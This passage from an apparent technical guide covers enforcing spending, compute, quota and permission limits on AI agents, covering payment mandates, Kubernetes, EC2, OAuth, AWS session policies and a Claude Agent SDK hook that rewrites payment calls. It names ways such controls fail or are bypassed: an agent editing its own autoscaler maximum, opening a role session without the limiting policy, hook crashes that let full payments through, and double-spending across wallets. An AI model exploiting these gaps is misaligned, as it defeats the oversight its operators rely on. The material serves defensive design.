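3. The merchant signs a checkout for the $185 tent, which has a new hash.
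4. The agent signs a new closed checkout mandate and a new closed payment mandate for $185.
5. The wallet checks the payment and issues a token, and the merchant checks the basket and completes the sale.

The best place to enforce the limit is just before the agent's key signs a mandate. AP2 suggests something similar, with deterministic code that verifies each closed mandate before signing it. That code can have access to both the limit and the basket, while neither the wallet nor the merchant has both. If the code stops the $240 purchase, no outside party has received a signed mandate, and the agent can go straight to the smaller basket.

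If the agent has already sent the $240 mandate, it must wait for a rejection receipt before presenting another, because otherwise both purchases might succeed. A lost receipt can therefore delay a purchase that the user would approve. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, and the mandates in its samples expire after an hour. After a long delay, the agent may have to ask the user to sign again.

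Removing an item can change other charges, so the new total isn't always the old total minus the item's price. Suppose the shop delivers free on orders above $200 and charges $20 below that. Without the stove, the order loses free delivery and comes to $205, which is still over the limit. The agent has to get a new signed checkout to learn the total, because subtracting $55 from the old one would give the wrong answer.

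The agent could also keep the basket and wait for a sale, as in AP2's example of a user who wants shoes once the price drops below $100. Waiting does no harm if the user doesn't need the tent soon, but she would have to sign a mandate that lasts longer than an hour.

### Whether the smaller basket is any use

The user can still use the tent without the stove. If the $240 basket had contained a $185 camera and a $55 memory card, removing the card would give the same total, but the user might have a camera that can't store her pictures. The amount range applies to both baskets in the same way because it limits only the total.

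The line-items constraint can distinguish them, but only by rejecting the smaller basket. In AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, each entry in the constraint lists one or more acceptable products and a quantity. The merchant matches the items in the basket to these entries. The basket passes only if the number of matches equals both the number of items the user required and the number in the basket. An order for one camera and one memory card requires two matches, so the merchant must reject a basket containing only the camera.

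AP2's example requires one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order for red shoes and socks passes, but any order without socks fails, even if it includes both pairs of shoes. The quantity must also match exactly, so a merchant must reject an order for ten boxes of paper if the mandate is for twelve.

A list of line items therefore makes the purchase all-or-nothing, which is often what the user wants. In another AP2 example, a user asks for two concert tickets for at most $1,000. If tickets cost $550 each, the agent can afford one, but the constraint prevents it from buying just one, since the user presumably doesn't want to go alone.

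In the tent and stove example, however, the agent can't remove the stove if the user's mandate lists it, even though doing so would reduce the payment to $185, which is within her limit. The failure would also come late, because the wallet checks only the payment mandate. It would approve the $185 and issue a token, and the merchant would then reject the basket. Code in front of the signing key should check both mandates before the agent signs either.

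AP2 v0.2 has no way to mark an item as optional. The user could leave out the line-items constraint and limit only the merchant and the amount, but the agent could then buy anything in the shop for up to $200. She could instead sign two pairs of mandates, one pair for both items and the other for the tent alone. If the agent used both pairs by mistake, she would get two tents.

Listing cheaper alternatives works better when the user has some in mind. If she accepts either the $55 stove or a $15 one, the agent can buy the tent and the $15 stove for exactly $200. A control that substituted a cheaper stove on its own would be making a new purchase, but here the user has already agreed to the $15 stove.

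The amount range has an optional minimum, but it limits only price, so it can't reliably express the minimum acceptable amount. A minimum of $150 would stop the agent from buying the stove alone for $55, but it would also prevent the agent from buying both items on sale for $140, which the user would have liked even better.

AP2 allows new types of constraint, so someone could define one with required and optional items. Every merchant that might receive it would need to support it, because older software wouldn't recognize the constraint and would treat it as failed. AP2 also doesn't support using one checkout mandate for several checkouts, so an agent can't buy a tent today and a stove next week under the same mandate. The specification leaves this to future extensions, which must prevent duplicate orders.

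For now, the user should list only the essential items and let the agent ask about the others. If the open mandate covers just the tent, the agent can buy it for $185 and then tell her that adding the stove would have taken the total over $200.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and introduced it in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a record of the cardholder's identity, her instructions to the agent, and the agent's dealings with the merchant. If she later disputes a purchase, everyone involved can check what she authorized.

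According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardizes how the parties define and communicate the user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes the evidence of that consent. Verifiable Intent can also work with other protocols. Its constraints cover merchants, line items, payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurring payments, according to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body. These constraints are nearly the same as AP2's.

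The signed record lets a merchant or issuer establish that a $240 payment exceeds the $200 the user approved, but it doesn't replace that payment with a $185 purchase within the limit. Fourez expects merchants to use the record to decide whether to seek further confirmation before completing an autonomous purchase, which amounts to escalation. The record would also help after a reduction, because the signed line items would show whether the user had agreed to buy the tent without the stove.

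### Payment tokens with a maximum

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, puts the limit in the payment token. The protocol's *Changelog* (2025) lists the Delegate Payment specification among the first documents published that September. Under this specification, a payment provider stores the user's card details and issues a token for a particular merchant and checkout, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The merchant uses the token to charge the card.

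A $240 charge should fail if the token's maximum is $200. The merchant has no authority to charge the excess, and the maximum does not by itself mean the merchant should charge $200 and ship fewer items. The agent has to change the basket or get a token with a higher maximum, which may require the user to approve the new price.

An AP2 payment mandate for $240 authorizes exactly that payment, so if the price falls to $185, the agent needs to sign a new one. A token with a $240 maximum could cover the $185 charge without any change. If the merchant finds that the stove is out of stock, for example, it can use the same token to charge for the tent alone.

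That flexibility saves a step, but it gives the user less protection against unwanted partial orders. She approved a maximum of $240 for a camera and a memory card, and a merchant that ships only the camera and charges $185 is still within the token's limit. The order terms have to state whether the merchant may ship a partial order. A builder can prevent partial orders by having the agent cancel any checkout whose items have changed and request a new approval.

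### Paying for actual usage with x402

Many services that agents buy have no fixed price up front. x402, a protocol originally from Coinbase, lets software pay for a web service as part of the request. Its "upto" scheme lets the buyer authorize a maximum amount. In the documented example, the buyer authorizes up to $0.10, and the service does the work and then charges the $0.04 it cost, so the other $0.06 never leaves the buyer's account.

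As with the fuel pump, the $0.10 is a ceiling, not a reduced payment. The difficult case is work that would cost more than the ceiling.

Suppose a translation service charges one cent per thousand words. A 4,000-word document costs $0.04. A 13,000-word contract would cost $0.13, but the service can collect only $0.10. It could translate the first 10,000 words and stop, finish the contract and lose $0.03, or refuse to start unless the limit is raised.

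If a buyer authorizes up to ten cents to translate a 13,000-word contract, and that covers only 10,000 words, a service that stops there spends the full amount without exceeding the limit. But the buyer may have paid for a contract without its final clauses. A partial translation of 13,000 words of customer reviews would probably still be useful. The service can't tell from the spending limit alone whether a partial translation is acceptable, so the buyer can include an instruction in the request, such as "complete documents only". The service should also state in advance what it does when it reaches the limit.

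A translator can count the words before starting, so it can reject the contract before the buyer has spent anything. A service that searches the web or runs a program may not know the cost until it is well into the work. It should save usable results as it goes and stop at a sensible point before the money runs out. If it doesn't, the buyer is better off setting a ceiling well above the expected cost or choosing a service with a fixed price.

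The service also measures its own usage. The software that processes the payment can check the buyer's signature and confirm that $0.04 is below $0.10, but it can't confirm that the service translated 4,000 words. The buyer can count the words itself, but it usually can't check how much computing time a remote service used.

A buyer should therefore treat the ceiling as the amount at risk. If an agent makes 1,000 requests that normally cost $0.04 each, the expected total is $40, but with a ceiling of $0.10 per request, the services could charge up to $100. Asking for an itemized usage record with each charge makes unusual charges easier to spot, though it doesn't prove that the figures are true. The company's control should reserve the full $0.10 for each request until the payment settles.

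### Several charges under one authorization

Once an x402 "upto" payment with a $0.10 maximum settles for $0.04, the control can release the other $0.06, because the x402 specification allows only one settlement for each authorization. The blockchain software company thirdweb has a version that allows several settlements under one signature, up to the maximum. With that version, the control has to keep the $0.06 reserved until the authorization expires or the buyer cancels it, because the service may still collect that money.

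The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, has sessions for repeated small payments. In a session that uses a deposit, the buyer sets money aside at the start. As the buyer uses the service, it signs messages, each for a higher running total. The seller can collect the latest total without sending every small payment to the blockchain separately.

Suppose a buyer sets a ceiling or deposit of $0.10, then requests three jobs that cost $0.04, $0.03 and $0.05. The table compares the position after the first two jobs, which cost $0.07 in total.

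| Arrangement | What the seller can still collect without a new signature | What the third job needs |
|---|---|---|
| x402 "upto" | Nothing | A new authorization, as the first two jobs did |
| thirdweb's version | $0.03 | A new authorization, since $0.03 is too little |
| Machine Payments Protocol session | Nothing above the signed total of $0.07 | At least $0.02 more in the deposit |

In a session, the buyer can stop signing when the service's work or usage figures look wrong. It then risks only the payment for the latest step, provided that the steps are small and its software checks the work or the figures before signing. An agent that signs every total it receives is no better protected than one that authorized the whole deposit at the start.

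Paying in small steps can still leave work unfinished. If the third job is a five-cent translation that stops after three cents, the buyer must either add money or accept what it has. Adding money often makes sense even if the buyer wouldn't have started the job at its full price, because another $0.02 completes a translation that is otherwise useless. Repeated top-ups could lead an agent to pay far more than it planned, so its deposit limit should apply to all the top-ups for a task combined.

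### Matching the amount to the purchase

A payment can be within its limit and still be the wrong amount for the goods. If the merchant's signed checkout is for $185 but the payment mandate is for $200, the user overpays by $15, and checking the payment against the user's $200 maximum won't detect the error.

According to its threat analysis, AP2 guards against mismatched purchases by linking the documents with hashes. A closed payment mandate contains the hash of its checkout, and each closed mandate contains the hash of the open mandate it relies on. The open payment mandate also identifies its open checkout mandate. The merchant must check the checkout hash against its latest checkout, so a stolen payment mandate for one basket shouldn't work for another.

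These links establish which checkout the payment is for, but someone still has to compare the amounts. The wallet may receive only the hash, which doesn't reveal the price. The verification rules in AP2 v0.2 require the payment processor to ensure that the payment credential is "appropriately scoped" to the checkout. A processor could reasonably take that to include the price, but the rules don't explicitly require it to compare the two totals.

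The processor should reject a payment unless the amount in the payment mandate, the total in the signed checkout and the amount it is about to charge are all equal. The agent's software should compare the first two before signing. This is particularly important after a reduction, when the agent may have a $240 checkout and a $185 checkout open at the same time.

Tokens and "upto" authorizations can't use the same test because they allow a range of charges. For a shopping token, the merchant's final order total can serve as the reference. For metered services, the buyer has only the seller's usage record and any measurements of its own.

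### One budget with several verifiers

A verifier can easily check a limit on a single payment by comparing it with the payment amount, but a budget is harder to check because the verifier must also account for every earlier payment.

Suppose a user gives her agent a $1,000 budget and lets it pay from either of two wallets. The agent makes a $600 payment from each. Each wallet has a record of only its own payment, so both approve, and the agent spends $1,200 in total. Every signature is valid, and each wallet correctly applies the budget to the payments in its record.

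AP2's threat analysis covers a related problem, in which a faulty or manipulated agent tries to approve several purchases with one open mandate. AP2 requires the part of the agent that a language model runs not to sign a mandate that overlaps earlier ones until it has received rejection receipts for them. The agent's software must also prevent the language model from altering those receipts. Wallets, networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The main safeguard is therefore in the agent's software, which the wallet can't inspect.

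A single wallet can prevent overspending by checking the budget and reserving the money in one step, as the control described earlier does. Two wallets would need a shared record that does the same.

EMVCo, the body that manages technical specifications for card payments, says in a draft framework that cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may require a persistent record of the user's authorization, shared by the companies involved. Its proposed Intent Services would let companies register, retrieve and update that record before, during and after a payment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

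A shared record would let more companies see information about the user's spending. EMVCo asked for comments on the draft by 30 September 2026, so builders can't rely on it yet.

In the meantime, a user can give each wallet its own $500 budget, which keeps the total within $1,000 but blocks any $600 purchase. Naming a single card in the payment mandate is usually simpler, because one wallet then handles every payment and can track the total.

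## Reducing compute, quota and access requests

An agent that runs software may ask for more machines, more memory or wider access to data than its limits allow. Some computing platforms automatically shrink the request, and others refuse it. Neither response suits every case. Ten web servers can handle most of the traffic that twelve can, but a program with three-quarters of the memory it needs may produce nothing.

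### An autoscaler that reduces

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a group of machines. It runs each copy of a program, called a replica, in a unit called a pod. Its horizontal autoscaler adds and removes replicas as demand changes, keeping their number between a minimum and a maximum that an operator sets.

Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the formula. The autoscaler multiplies the current number of replicas by their average load, divides by the target load and rounds up. Suppose a shop's website has 10 replicas, each using 90% of the processor time it requested, and the target is 50%:

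10 × 90 / 50 = 18

If the autoscaler would otherwise go from 10 replicas to 18 but the maximum is 12, it runs 12. It also limits how fast the number can grow, but the default rate allows doubling within 15 seconds, so only the maximum prevents the jump to 18.

The total load is 900% of one replica's request, so each of the 12 replicas runs at 75%. The website has less spare capacity than the operator wanted, but it still keeps up with its visitors. The formula gives 18 replicas, but the minimum acceptable number for this load is nine if a replica can't use more processor time than it requested. With eight, visitors would wait in a queue that keeps growing.

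A maximum of eight would also hide part of the shortage. The replicas can't register more than 100% load, so the formula would give 8 × 100 / 50, or 16.

Kubernetes' *HorizontalPodAutoscaler Walkthrough* describes a status condition, `ScalingLimited`, that is true when the maximum or minimum has capped the number of replicas. The condition doesn't include the uncapped figure of 18, so an agent that needs it has to calculate it from the load. By default the autoscaler repeats its calculation every 15 seconds, and 12 replicas at 75% give 18 again, so the condition remains true until demand falls or somebody raises the maximum. A few minutes of this during a sale may not matter, but an operator should probably be told if it lasts for hours.

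The maximum protects the company only if the agent can't edit it. An agent with permission to change the autoscaler's settings can raise it from 12 to 18 and get its full request.

Kubernetes also has a vertical autoscaler, which changes the processor time and memory that each pod requests. An operator can set a maximum here too, and the autoscaler lowers any recommendation that exceeds it. Its status shows the recommendation with and without the maximum applied, which is more useful to an agent than a simple approval or refusal.

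### Quotas that refuse

A ResourceQuota limits the total resources that one team's part of a Kubernetes cluster can use. Kubernetes' *Policies* gives the example of a quota of four GPUs. If the team's programs already use two and an agent asks for a pod with three, Kubernetes rejects the whole request instead of granting the two GPUs that remain. It returns a "403 Forbidden" error with a message explaining which constraint the request broke.

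A LimitRange sets a minimum and maximum for individual pods and containers (a container is the packaged program inside a pod) and rejects requests outside that range. If the maximum is one processor core, a container that requests two cores gets none.

The only edit a LimitRange makes to a request is to fill in missing values, and this can make the request invalid. In an example from Kubernetes, a container requests 0.7 of a core, which is within the one-core maximum, but doesn't state an upper limit. The LimitRange adds a default limit of 0.5, which is below the request, so Kubernetes rejects the pod. The same pod runs if its author sets both the request and the limit to 0.7. A control that changes one field of a request has to check the related fields as well.

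Refusing individual pods can also reduce a group without anyone deciding that the smaller number is enough. An agent often asks for a Deployment, which is a set of identical pods. If it asks for 12 pods with one GPU each and the quota has room for only 10, Kubernetes accepts the Deployment, creates 10 pods and rejects 2. The agent receives a success message for the Deployment, so it has to check the count of ready pods ("10/12") to find the shortfall.

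Ten of the twelve pods would be enough for web servers, but some training programs run on many GPUs that constantly exchange results, and they can't start until every pod is present. The ten pods then occupy GPUs while waiting for the other two. Two such jobs can also block each other. If each needs eight GPUs and holds six on a 12-GPU cluster, neither can start. Batch schedulers such as Volcano prevent this with gang scheduling, which starts a whole group of pods or none of it.

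Lowering a quota doesn't stop pods that are already running. An operator who cuts an agent's quota from four GPUs to two in an emergency must also shut down the extra pods. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* also advises administrators to restrict who can change or delete a quota.

### Minimum and maximum machine counts

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines through Amazon EC2. Every request to start machines includes a minimum and a maximum number. AWS's *RunInstances* states that EC2 starts none if it lacks the capacity for the minimum. If it has enough for the minimum but not the maximum, it starts as many as it can, according to AWS's *maxCount*.

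With a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 10, the results are as follows.

| Machines available | Machines EC2 starts |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 |

The minimum here is the minimum acceptable amount, which a card payment message has no field for. It works only if someone sets it carefully. The first example in AWS's documentation has a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 3, but the accompanying text describes it as launching three machines. A developer who copies those numbers into an agent's tool allows AWS to launch only one machine, even for a job that needs all three.

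An EC2 request can specify a minimum and maximum number of machines, so Amazon can partly fill it when machines are short. This range isn't designed for requests that exceed a limit, since AWS requires both numbers to be within the account's quota. Applying a company's own limit takes a separate step at the enforcement point. For example, if an agent asks for 8 to 12 machines and the company allows 10, the control lowers the maximum to 10 and leaves the minimum at 8. If EC2 has only nine machines, the agent gets nine. If the company allows only six, which is below the minimum, the control has to refuse the request or ask a person.

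EC2's response lists the machines it started but has no field that marks the result as partial, so the agent has to count them. New machines begin as "pending" and are ready only once they are "running", so the agent should count the running machines before it starts work.

AWS also recommends splitting very large requests to speed up launches, for example into five requests for 100 machines instead of one for 500. Each minimum applies to a single request, so the agent can't use it to require all 500. If the fifth request fails, the other 400 machines can't do the job, but the company pays for them until the agent notices and shuts them down.

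### Requests to raise a quota

Cloud providers sometimes grant part of a requested quota increase. AWS's support staff can approve a smaller increase than the customer asked for, and Google Cloud's quota records have separate fields for the customer's preferred value and the value Google granted.

A partial increase does little harm by itself, because a quota limits how much a customer may rent, and the customer pays only for what it uses. An agent that requests an increase from 20 machines to 100 and gets 60 can continue with 60 or ask again, though the quota doesn't guarantee that 60 will be available when it needs them. But the quota may be the last limit on what a faulty agent can spend, so a person in the company should approve any increase, including a partial one, before the agent asks the provider.

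### Less compute, and no result

Suppose an agent wants to train a model on eight GPUs for 50 hours, or 400 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the job would cost $1,000. The budget has $750 left, enough for 300 GPU-hours, and the program saves no work until it finishes.

If a control grants 300 GPU-hours, the company spends $750 and gets no result. If the company approves the full job the following week, the program has to start over, and the total comes to $1,750. Refusing the first request would have saved $750.

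Many training programs avoid this by saving checkpoints, copies of their progress from which they can resume. $750 pays for 37.5 hours, so if the program saves a checkpoint every hour, the company loses only the last half hour of work, worth $10. A well-designed control would avoid that loss too by stopping the program at the last checkpoint, after 37 hours. The program can complete the other 13 hours when there is money for them.

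Checkpoints preserve progress, but a half-trained model may be no use to anyone. If the finished model is worth $1,500 and the unfinished one is worth nothing, the company gains $500 when the job finishes and loses about $750 when it doesn't. With a probability q of getting the rest of the money, starting makes sense only if:

500q > 750(1 − q)

That requires q to be above 60%. A control could grant 300 GPU-hours if next month's budget is almost certain to cover the rest, and otherwise refuse or ask. It could also reserve part of next month's budget in advance, which removes most of the doubt.

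### Slowing a job and stopping it

The company might instead allow, say, no more than six GPUs at once. Six GPUs can do the same 400 GPU-hours of work in about 67 hours, provided the work divides evenly. The job finishes about 17 hours late and still costs $1,000.

This cut is harmless only if the control also changes the time limit. Many schedulers stop a job when its requested time runs out. If the control reduces eight GPUs to six but leaves the limit at 50 hours, the job gets 300 GPU-hours and stops unfinished, as it did with the $750 budget. The control should either extend the limit to at least 67 hours or refuse the request.

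The two kinds of limit therefore need different responses. Granting a job fewer GPUs can keep it within a GPU limit, but doesn't help it stay within a budget, because the total work stays the same. A program with less processor time, less network speed or fewer parallel workers can usually still finish if it runs for longer, although a deadline can make a slow result worthless. A program that gets less running time or fewer GPU-hours than it needs can't finish unless it can resume later.

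### Memory

Kubernetes enforces processor and memory limits differently. A container that reaches its processor limit runs more slowly, but the operating system kills a container that exceeds its memory limit.

Suppose a program that merges sales records needs 32 GB of memory, but only in its third hour, when it combines all the files. If it gets 24 GB, it will seem to work for most of three hours, then crash without producing anything. Kubernetes may then restart it. Its jobs allow six retries by default, so reducing the request instead of refusing it could waste seven runs, or about 21 hours.

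The minimum memory to declare is the program's peak use, which earlier runs can show, plus a margin. Average use is too low. When Kubernetes reports `OOMKilled` (out of memory), rerunning the job with the same amount of memory won't help. The agent needs either the full 32 GB or a version of the program that merges the files in smaller groups.

The vertical autoscaler's maximum therefore needs more care than the horizontal one's. If an operator sets it below a program's peak memory use, the program will keep failing and won't be cheaper to run.

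### Answers cut off at a token limit

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies pay for each one. A program that calls a model normally sets a maximum number of output tokens. Lowering this maximum from 2,000 to 1,000 generally cuts longer answers off at the limit, sometimes in the middle of a word, instead of making the model write shorter ones. Asking for a 300-word answer works better, with a limit somewhat above the expected length as a safeguard.

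A cut-off answer may still be useful, depending on what it was for. A list of 20 product names that stops after 14 is still useful. A summary may mislead the reader if the cut removes the main warning from its last paragraph, and a program missing its last lines probably won't run.

A tool call that is cut off partway can cause a payment of the wrong amount. Agents often write tool requests as structured text, such as a payee followed by an amount. If the text of a $600 request stops after "60", the request is incomplete and ordinary software rejects it. But some programs repair incomplete text by adding the missing brackets, which would produce a valid request for $60. Spending controls would not block a payment that small.

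Models that reason before answering can reach the token limit before they produce an answer, because reasoning tokens usually count toward it. A company can then pay for 1,000 tokens and receive an empty reply.

Most model providers return a stop reason that shows whether an answer finished or reached the limit. A program should check it before using the answer and should discard any unfinished tool call. Raising the limit and asking again usually causes less trouble than acting on half an instruction.

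### Narrowing access with OAuth

Scope narrowing means granting fewer permissions than the agent requested. OAuth 2.0, a standard that many apps use to request access to a user's data in another app, has supported it for years. The app requests a scope, or list of permissions. An authorization server gets the user's decision and issues an access token, which the app presents whenever it uses the data.

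*OAuth 2.0* (RFC 6749; Hardt, 2012) lets the server issue a token with fewer rights than the client requested. If the granted scope differs from the requested one, the server must include the granted scope in its response. If the response has no scope field, the client can assume it received everything it requested.

An agent might request permission to read a user's calendar and add meetings. If the user allows only reading, the response lists only that permission. The agent's software can detect the missing permission before the agent starts work by comparing the response with the request. If the software doesn't make this comparison, the agent may spend an hour arranging a meeting by email and then fail to add it to the calendar.

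The server may also refuse the request. The error `invalid_scope` covers permissions that the server doesn't recognize and, when the client collects its token, permissions beyond those the user granted. The server's designer largely decides which requests it narrows and which it refuses, and the client can't mark a permission as essential. An agent that needs both calendar permissions therefore has to check the token for both and stop if either is missing. An unwanted token is much easier to deal with than an unwanted payment, because nothing happens until the agent uses it.

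Permissions can also shrink after they are granted. Tokens expire, so an agent that works for weeks has to renew them. *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, a message on the OAuth working group's mailing list, interprets the specification as allowing the server to return a narrower scope at renewal. An agent should therefore compare the returned scope with its previous one each time it renews a token.

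### Requests with amounts and details

An OAuth scope such as "make payments" can't express "pay €45 to Merchant A". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a structured request that can. In one example, a client requests permission to pay €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The server must return the details the user granted, although it may omit some values.

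The format could therefore carry a reduced payment, with €123.50 in the request and €100 in the response. But the specification has no general rule for lowering an amount and no standard field for a minimum, so each payment service would have to define both. When a client collects its token, the server refuses details that go beyond what the user approved, rather than reducing them to fit.

Narrowing a structured request can take more than deleting items from it. In another example, a client asks to read and write a customer's contacts and photos, using one entry that lists two actions and two kinds of data and so covers all four combinations. Suppose the company wants to remove only the right to change contacts. Deleting "write" would also stop the client from changing photos, and deleting "contacts" would also stop it from reading contacts. The control has to replace the entry with two,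 one for reading both kinds of data and one for writing photos.

Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to compare two such requests, because the same words mean different things in different services. In some services "write" includes "read", so deleting "read" from a request for both changes nothing. A generic control that counts permissions could report a reduction when the agent has the same access as before. The builder therefore has to write the comparison separately for each service.

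The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for requests with insufficient details, along with structured information that helps the client correct them. An agent that received this error could ask for the right permissions instead of guessing.

### AWS session policies

When several spending limits apply, the permitted amount is the smallest of them. The equivalent for permissions is the intersection, which contains only the permissions that appear in every applicable set.

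AWS applies this rule to temporary access. A program can take on a role, which comes with a set of permissions, and attach a session policy as it does so. The session gets only the permissions that both the role and the policy allow. If the role can read the sales, payroll and inventory folders, and the session policy allows sales and contracts, the session can read only sales. (A policy attached to the storage itself can still grant rights directly to that session.)

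A company can use a session policy to narrow an agent's access for each task. The enforcement point should open the session and give the agent only the temporary credentials, because an agent that can take on the role itself could open another session without the policy.

The intersection never exceeds either set, so it is a safe way to calculate the permitted access. Unlike OAuth, AWS doesn't return a list of what remains. Unless the enforcement point works out the difference and includes it in its reply, the agent wouldn't discover that it can't read contracts until a request fails.

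Removing one permission can also leave an action half-finished if it needs two. Moving a file usually means copying it and then deleting the original. If the control grants the right to copy but not to delete, the agent leaves two copies, and people may edit both. A tool that moves files should request the two rights together and accept both or neither.

### A report built on half the accounts

Some systems leave out the data that the agent isn't allowed to see and return the rest as though it were complete, whereas a failed request at least shows that something is missing.

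Suppose a finance manager asks an agent how much customers owe the company in overdue invoices. The agent requests access to all 40 customer accounts, and the control reduces the request to the 20 in the agent's region. The database returns those 20 without an error. The agent adds up their overdue balances and reports a total of $180,000, but customers actually owe $410,000. The manager uses the lower figure to decide how much of the debt to chase before the end of the year.

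Doubling the result would give $360,000, which is still too low because the customers with the largest debts happen to be in the other half. If the control had refused the request, the manager would have had no report and would have looked for the figure elsewhere.

The same narrowing would have done no harm if the manager had asked the agent to send reminders to customers with overdue invoices. Each of the 20 reminders is useful without the others, and someone else can send the rest. The minimum acceptable access depends on the task, even when the data is the same. Totals, averages and rankings generally require access to every account. So do claims that something doesn't exist, like "no customer has paid twice", because the duplicate may be in an account the agent can't read.

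The safest fix is to make it clear when data is missing. The PostgreSQL database can hide rows that a user isn't allowed to see, and normally does so without an error. It also has a setting that makes a query fail if any rows would have been hidden. Its backup tool uses this setting by default, because missing rows could otherwise go unnoticed until somebody needed the backup. An agent that calculates totals could also overlook missing rows, and could use the same setting.

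If the company would rather have a partial report than none, the software that produces the report should label it with its coverage, such as "20 of 40 accounts, northern region only". Leaving the label to the agent is riskier, since the agent may not know that the other 20 accounts exist. If the number of hidden accounts is confidential, the software should label the figures only as incomplete.

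A builder can start from the defaults below and change them for particular tasks.

| Resource | Divisible? | Minimum to declare | Sign of failure | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server replicas | Yes, while they can handle the load | Enough for the current load | `ScalingLimited` stays true, or pages become slow | Reduce, and alert the operator if the shortage lasts |
| Machines for separate tasks | Yes | The smallest number worth the setup cost | Fewer machines in the response than requested | Reduce |
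| Machines that must work together | Usually not | The full number | Some pods wait for others that never start | Start the whole group or none |
| GPU-hours without checkpoints | No | The full job | The time runs out before the program saves anything | Refuse or ask |
| GPU-hours with checkpoints | Yes, if the rest is likely to follow | Enough to reach a checkpoint | The job stops and nobody resumes it | Reduce to a checkpoint and reserve the rest |
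| Memory | Not below peak use | Peak use plus a margin | `OOMKilled` | Refuse, or change the program to use less |
| Model output tokens | Sometimes for prose and lists, never for tool calls | Expected length, including any reasoning | The stop reason shows that the answer reached the limit | Discard unfinished tool calls and ask again |
| Access for separate items | Yes | One item | The granted list is shorter than the requested one | Narrow, and list what is missing |
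| Access for a total or a search | No | Every relevant account | The count of accounts is too low, often without an error | Refuse, or label the result as incomplete |
| Permissions that work together | No | The whole set | The agent completes one step and fails at the next | Grant all of them or none |

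## Rewriting the agent's tool call and reporting the change

The finance manager's total was wrong because the database's reply didn't show that half the accounts were missing. A reduced payment can mislead in the same way. If a control cuts a $600 payment to $360 and the payment tool returns "success", the agent will probably report the invoice as paid. A builder who lets a control rewrite requests therefore has to change the call safely and make sure the agent gets an accurate result.

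### How the control changes a call

For the $600 invoice, the inputs in the agent's tool call might look like this:

```json
{
  "payee": "Harlow Print",
  "invoice": "2041",
  "amount_cents": 60000,
  "memo": "Payment in full for invoice 2041"
}
```

The enforcement point intercepts the call and reserves the $360 left in the monthly budget. Then it builds a new call with the same payee and invoice number.

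If the control changed only the amount, the supplier would receive $360 marked "Payment in full", which could start a dispute about whether accepting it settles the debt. The control should write its own memo whenever it reduces a payment.

Next, the control checks the new call against every rule, because a smaller payment can break a rule that the larger one didn't. For example, the company might require a person to approve any part payment, or its bank might not send less than $400 abroad. Either rule could stop the $360 payment without affecting the original $600 request. If the new call fails, the control should release the reservation and refuse or escalate the original request. Trying further amounts could produce a payment that has little to do with what the agent requested.

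The tool then runs the new call, and the control records the original call, the rewritten call, the rule behind the change and the tool's result. If the original call were not recorded, an auditor would find a $360 payment that looks like the agent's own choice.

### A payment limit in the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, lets builders add hooks, which are functions that run at fixed points in the agent's work. A `PreToolUse` hook runs after the model has written a tool call and before the tool acts on it. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, the hook can allow the call, deny it, ask a person to approve it, or defer it so that another program can resume it later. It can also return `updatedInput`, which replaces the tool's input.

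The Python code below limits a payment. `reserve_grant` stands for the calculation, reservation and rule checks described above, and `explain` writes a message with the amounts.

```python
async def limit_payment(input_data, tool_use_id, context):
    call = input_data["tool_input"]
    granted = reserve_grant(call, tool_use_id)

    if granted == call["amount_cents"]:
        return {}          # no change; the usual checks apply

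    output = {"hookEventName": "PreToolUse"}
    if granted == 0:
        output["permissionDecision"] = "deny"
        output["permissionDecisionReason"] = explain(call, granted)
    else:
        output["permissionDecision"] = "allow"
        output["updatedInput"] = {
            **call,
            "amount_cents": granted,
            "memo": f"Part payment for invoice {call['invoice']}",
        }
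        output["additionalContext"] = explain(call, granted)
    return {"hookSpecificOutput": output}

payment_hook = HookMatcher(
    matcher="mcp__bank__pay_supplier",
    hooks=[limit_payment],
    on_failure="block",
)
```

The new input replaces the old one, so the code copies the payee and invoice number into it. Claude Code applies its permission rules to the changed input, and a deny rule still blocks the call even if the hook returned "allow". If the call is blocked, the control has to release the $360 it reserved.

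Returning "allow" also skips the normal prompt for a person to approve the call. That is reasonable for a tool the builder has marked as divisible. For other tools, the hook can return "ask", which shows the $360 version to a person before anything runs. It can also omit the decision, and the new input then goes through the usual checks.

The last line of the code sets `on_failure` to "block" so that the call is stopped if the hook function crashes. By default, a call whose hook function crashes goes ahead to the usual permission checks, according to Anthropic's guide to SDK hooks. If the budget database were down and `reserve_grant` raised an error, the full $600 request could then go through. A hook function that times out blocks the call even without this setting, but a hook written as a separate shell command does so only if the builder sets the same option.

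Hooks for the same call run in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. A second hook that checks payments may therefore run on the $600 call and never on the $360 one. One hook should do the whole reduction and run all the checks that depend on the amount.

An application can also use the SDK's `canUseTool` callback to ask a person about a request or to change the tool's input. It is the wrong place for a spending limit because, as Anthropic notes, it runs only when nothing earlier has approved the call. A payment tool on the automatically approved list would bypass the limit.

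If the model sets a time limit for a shell command above the allowed maximum, Claude Code automatically lowers it to the maximum and runs the command. Most commands finish well before the limit, so the change doesn't affect them, but a long one may stop partway, like the training job that ran out of GPU-hours.

### Whether the model learns of the change

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* described an "Approve with changes" option, which lets a person or program edit a tool call before it runs. The model "sees the result but isn't told you changed anything". The current version of the guide still lists the option.

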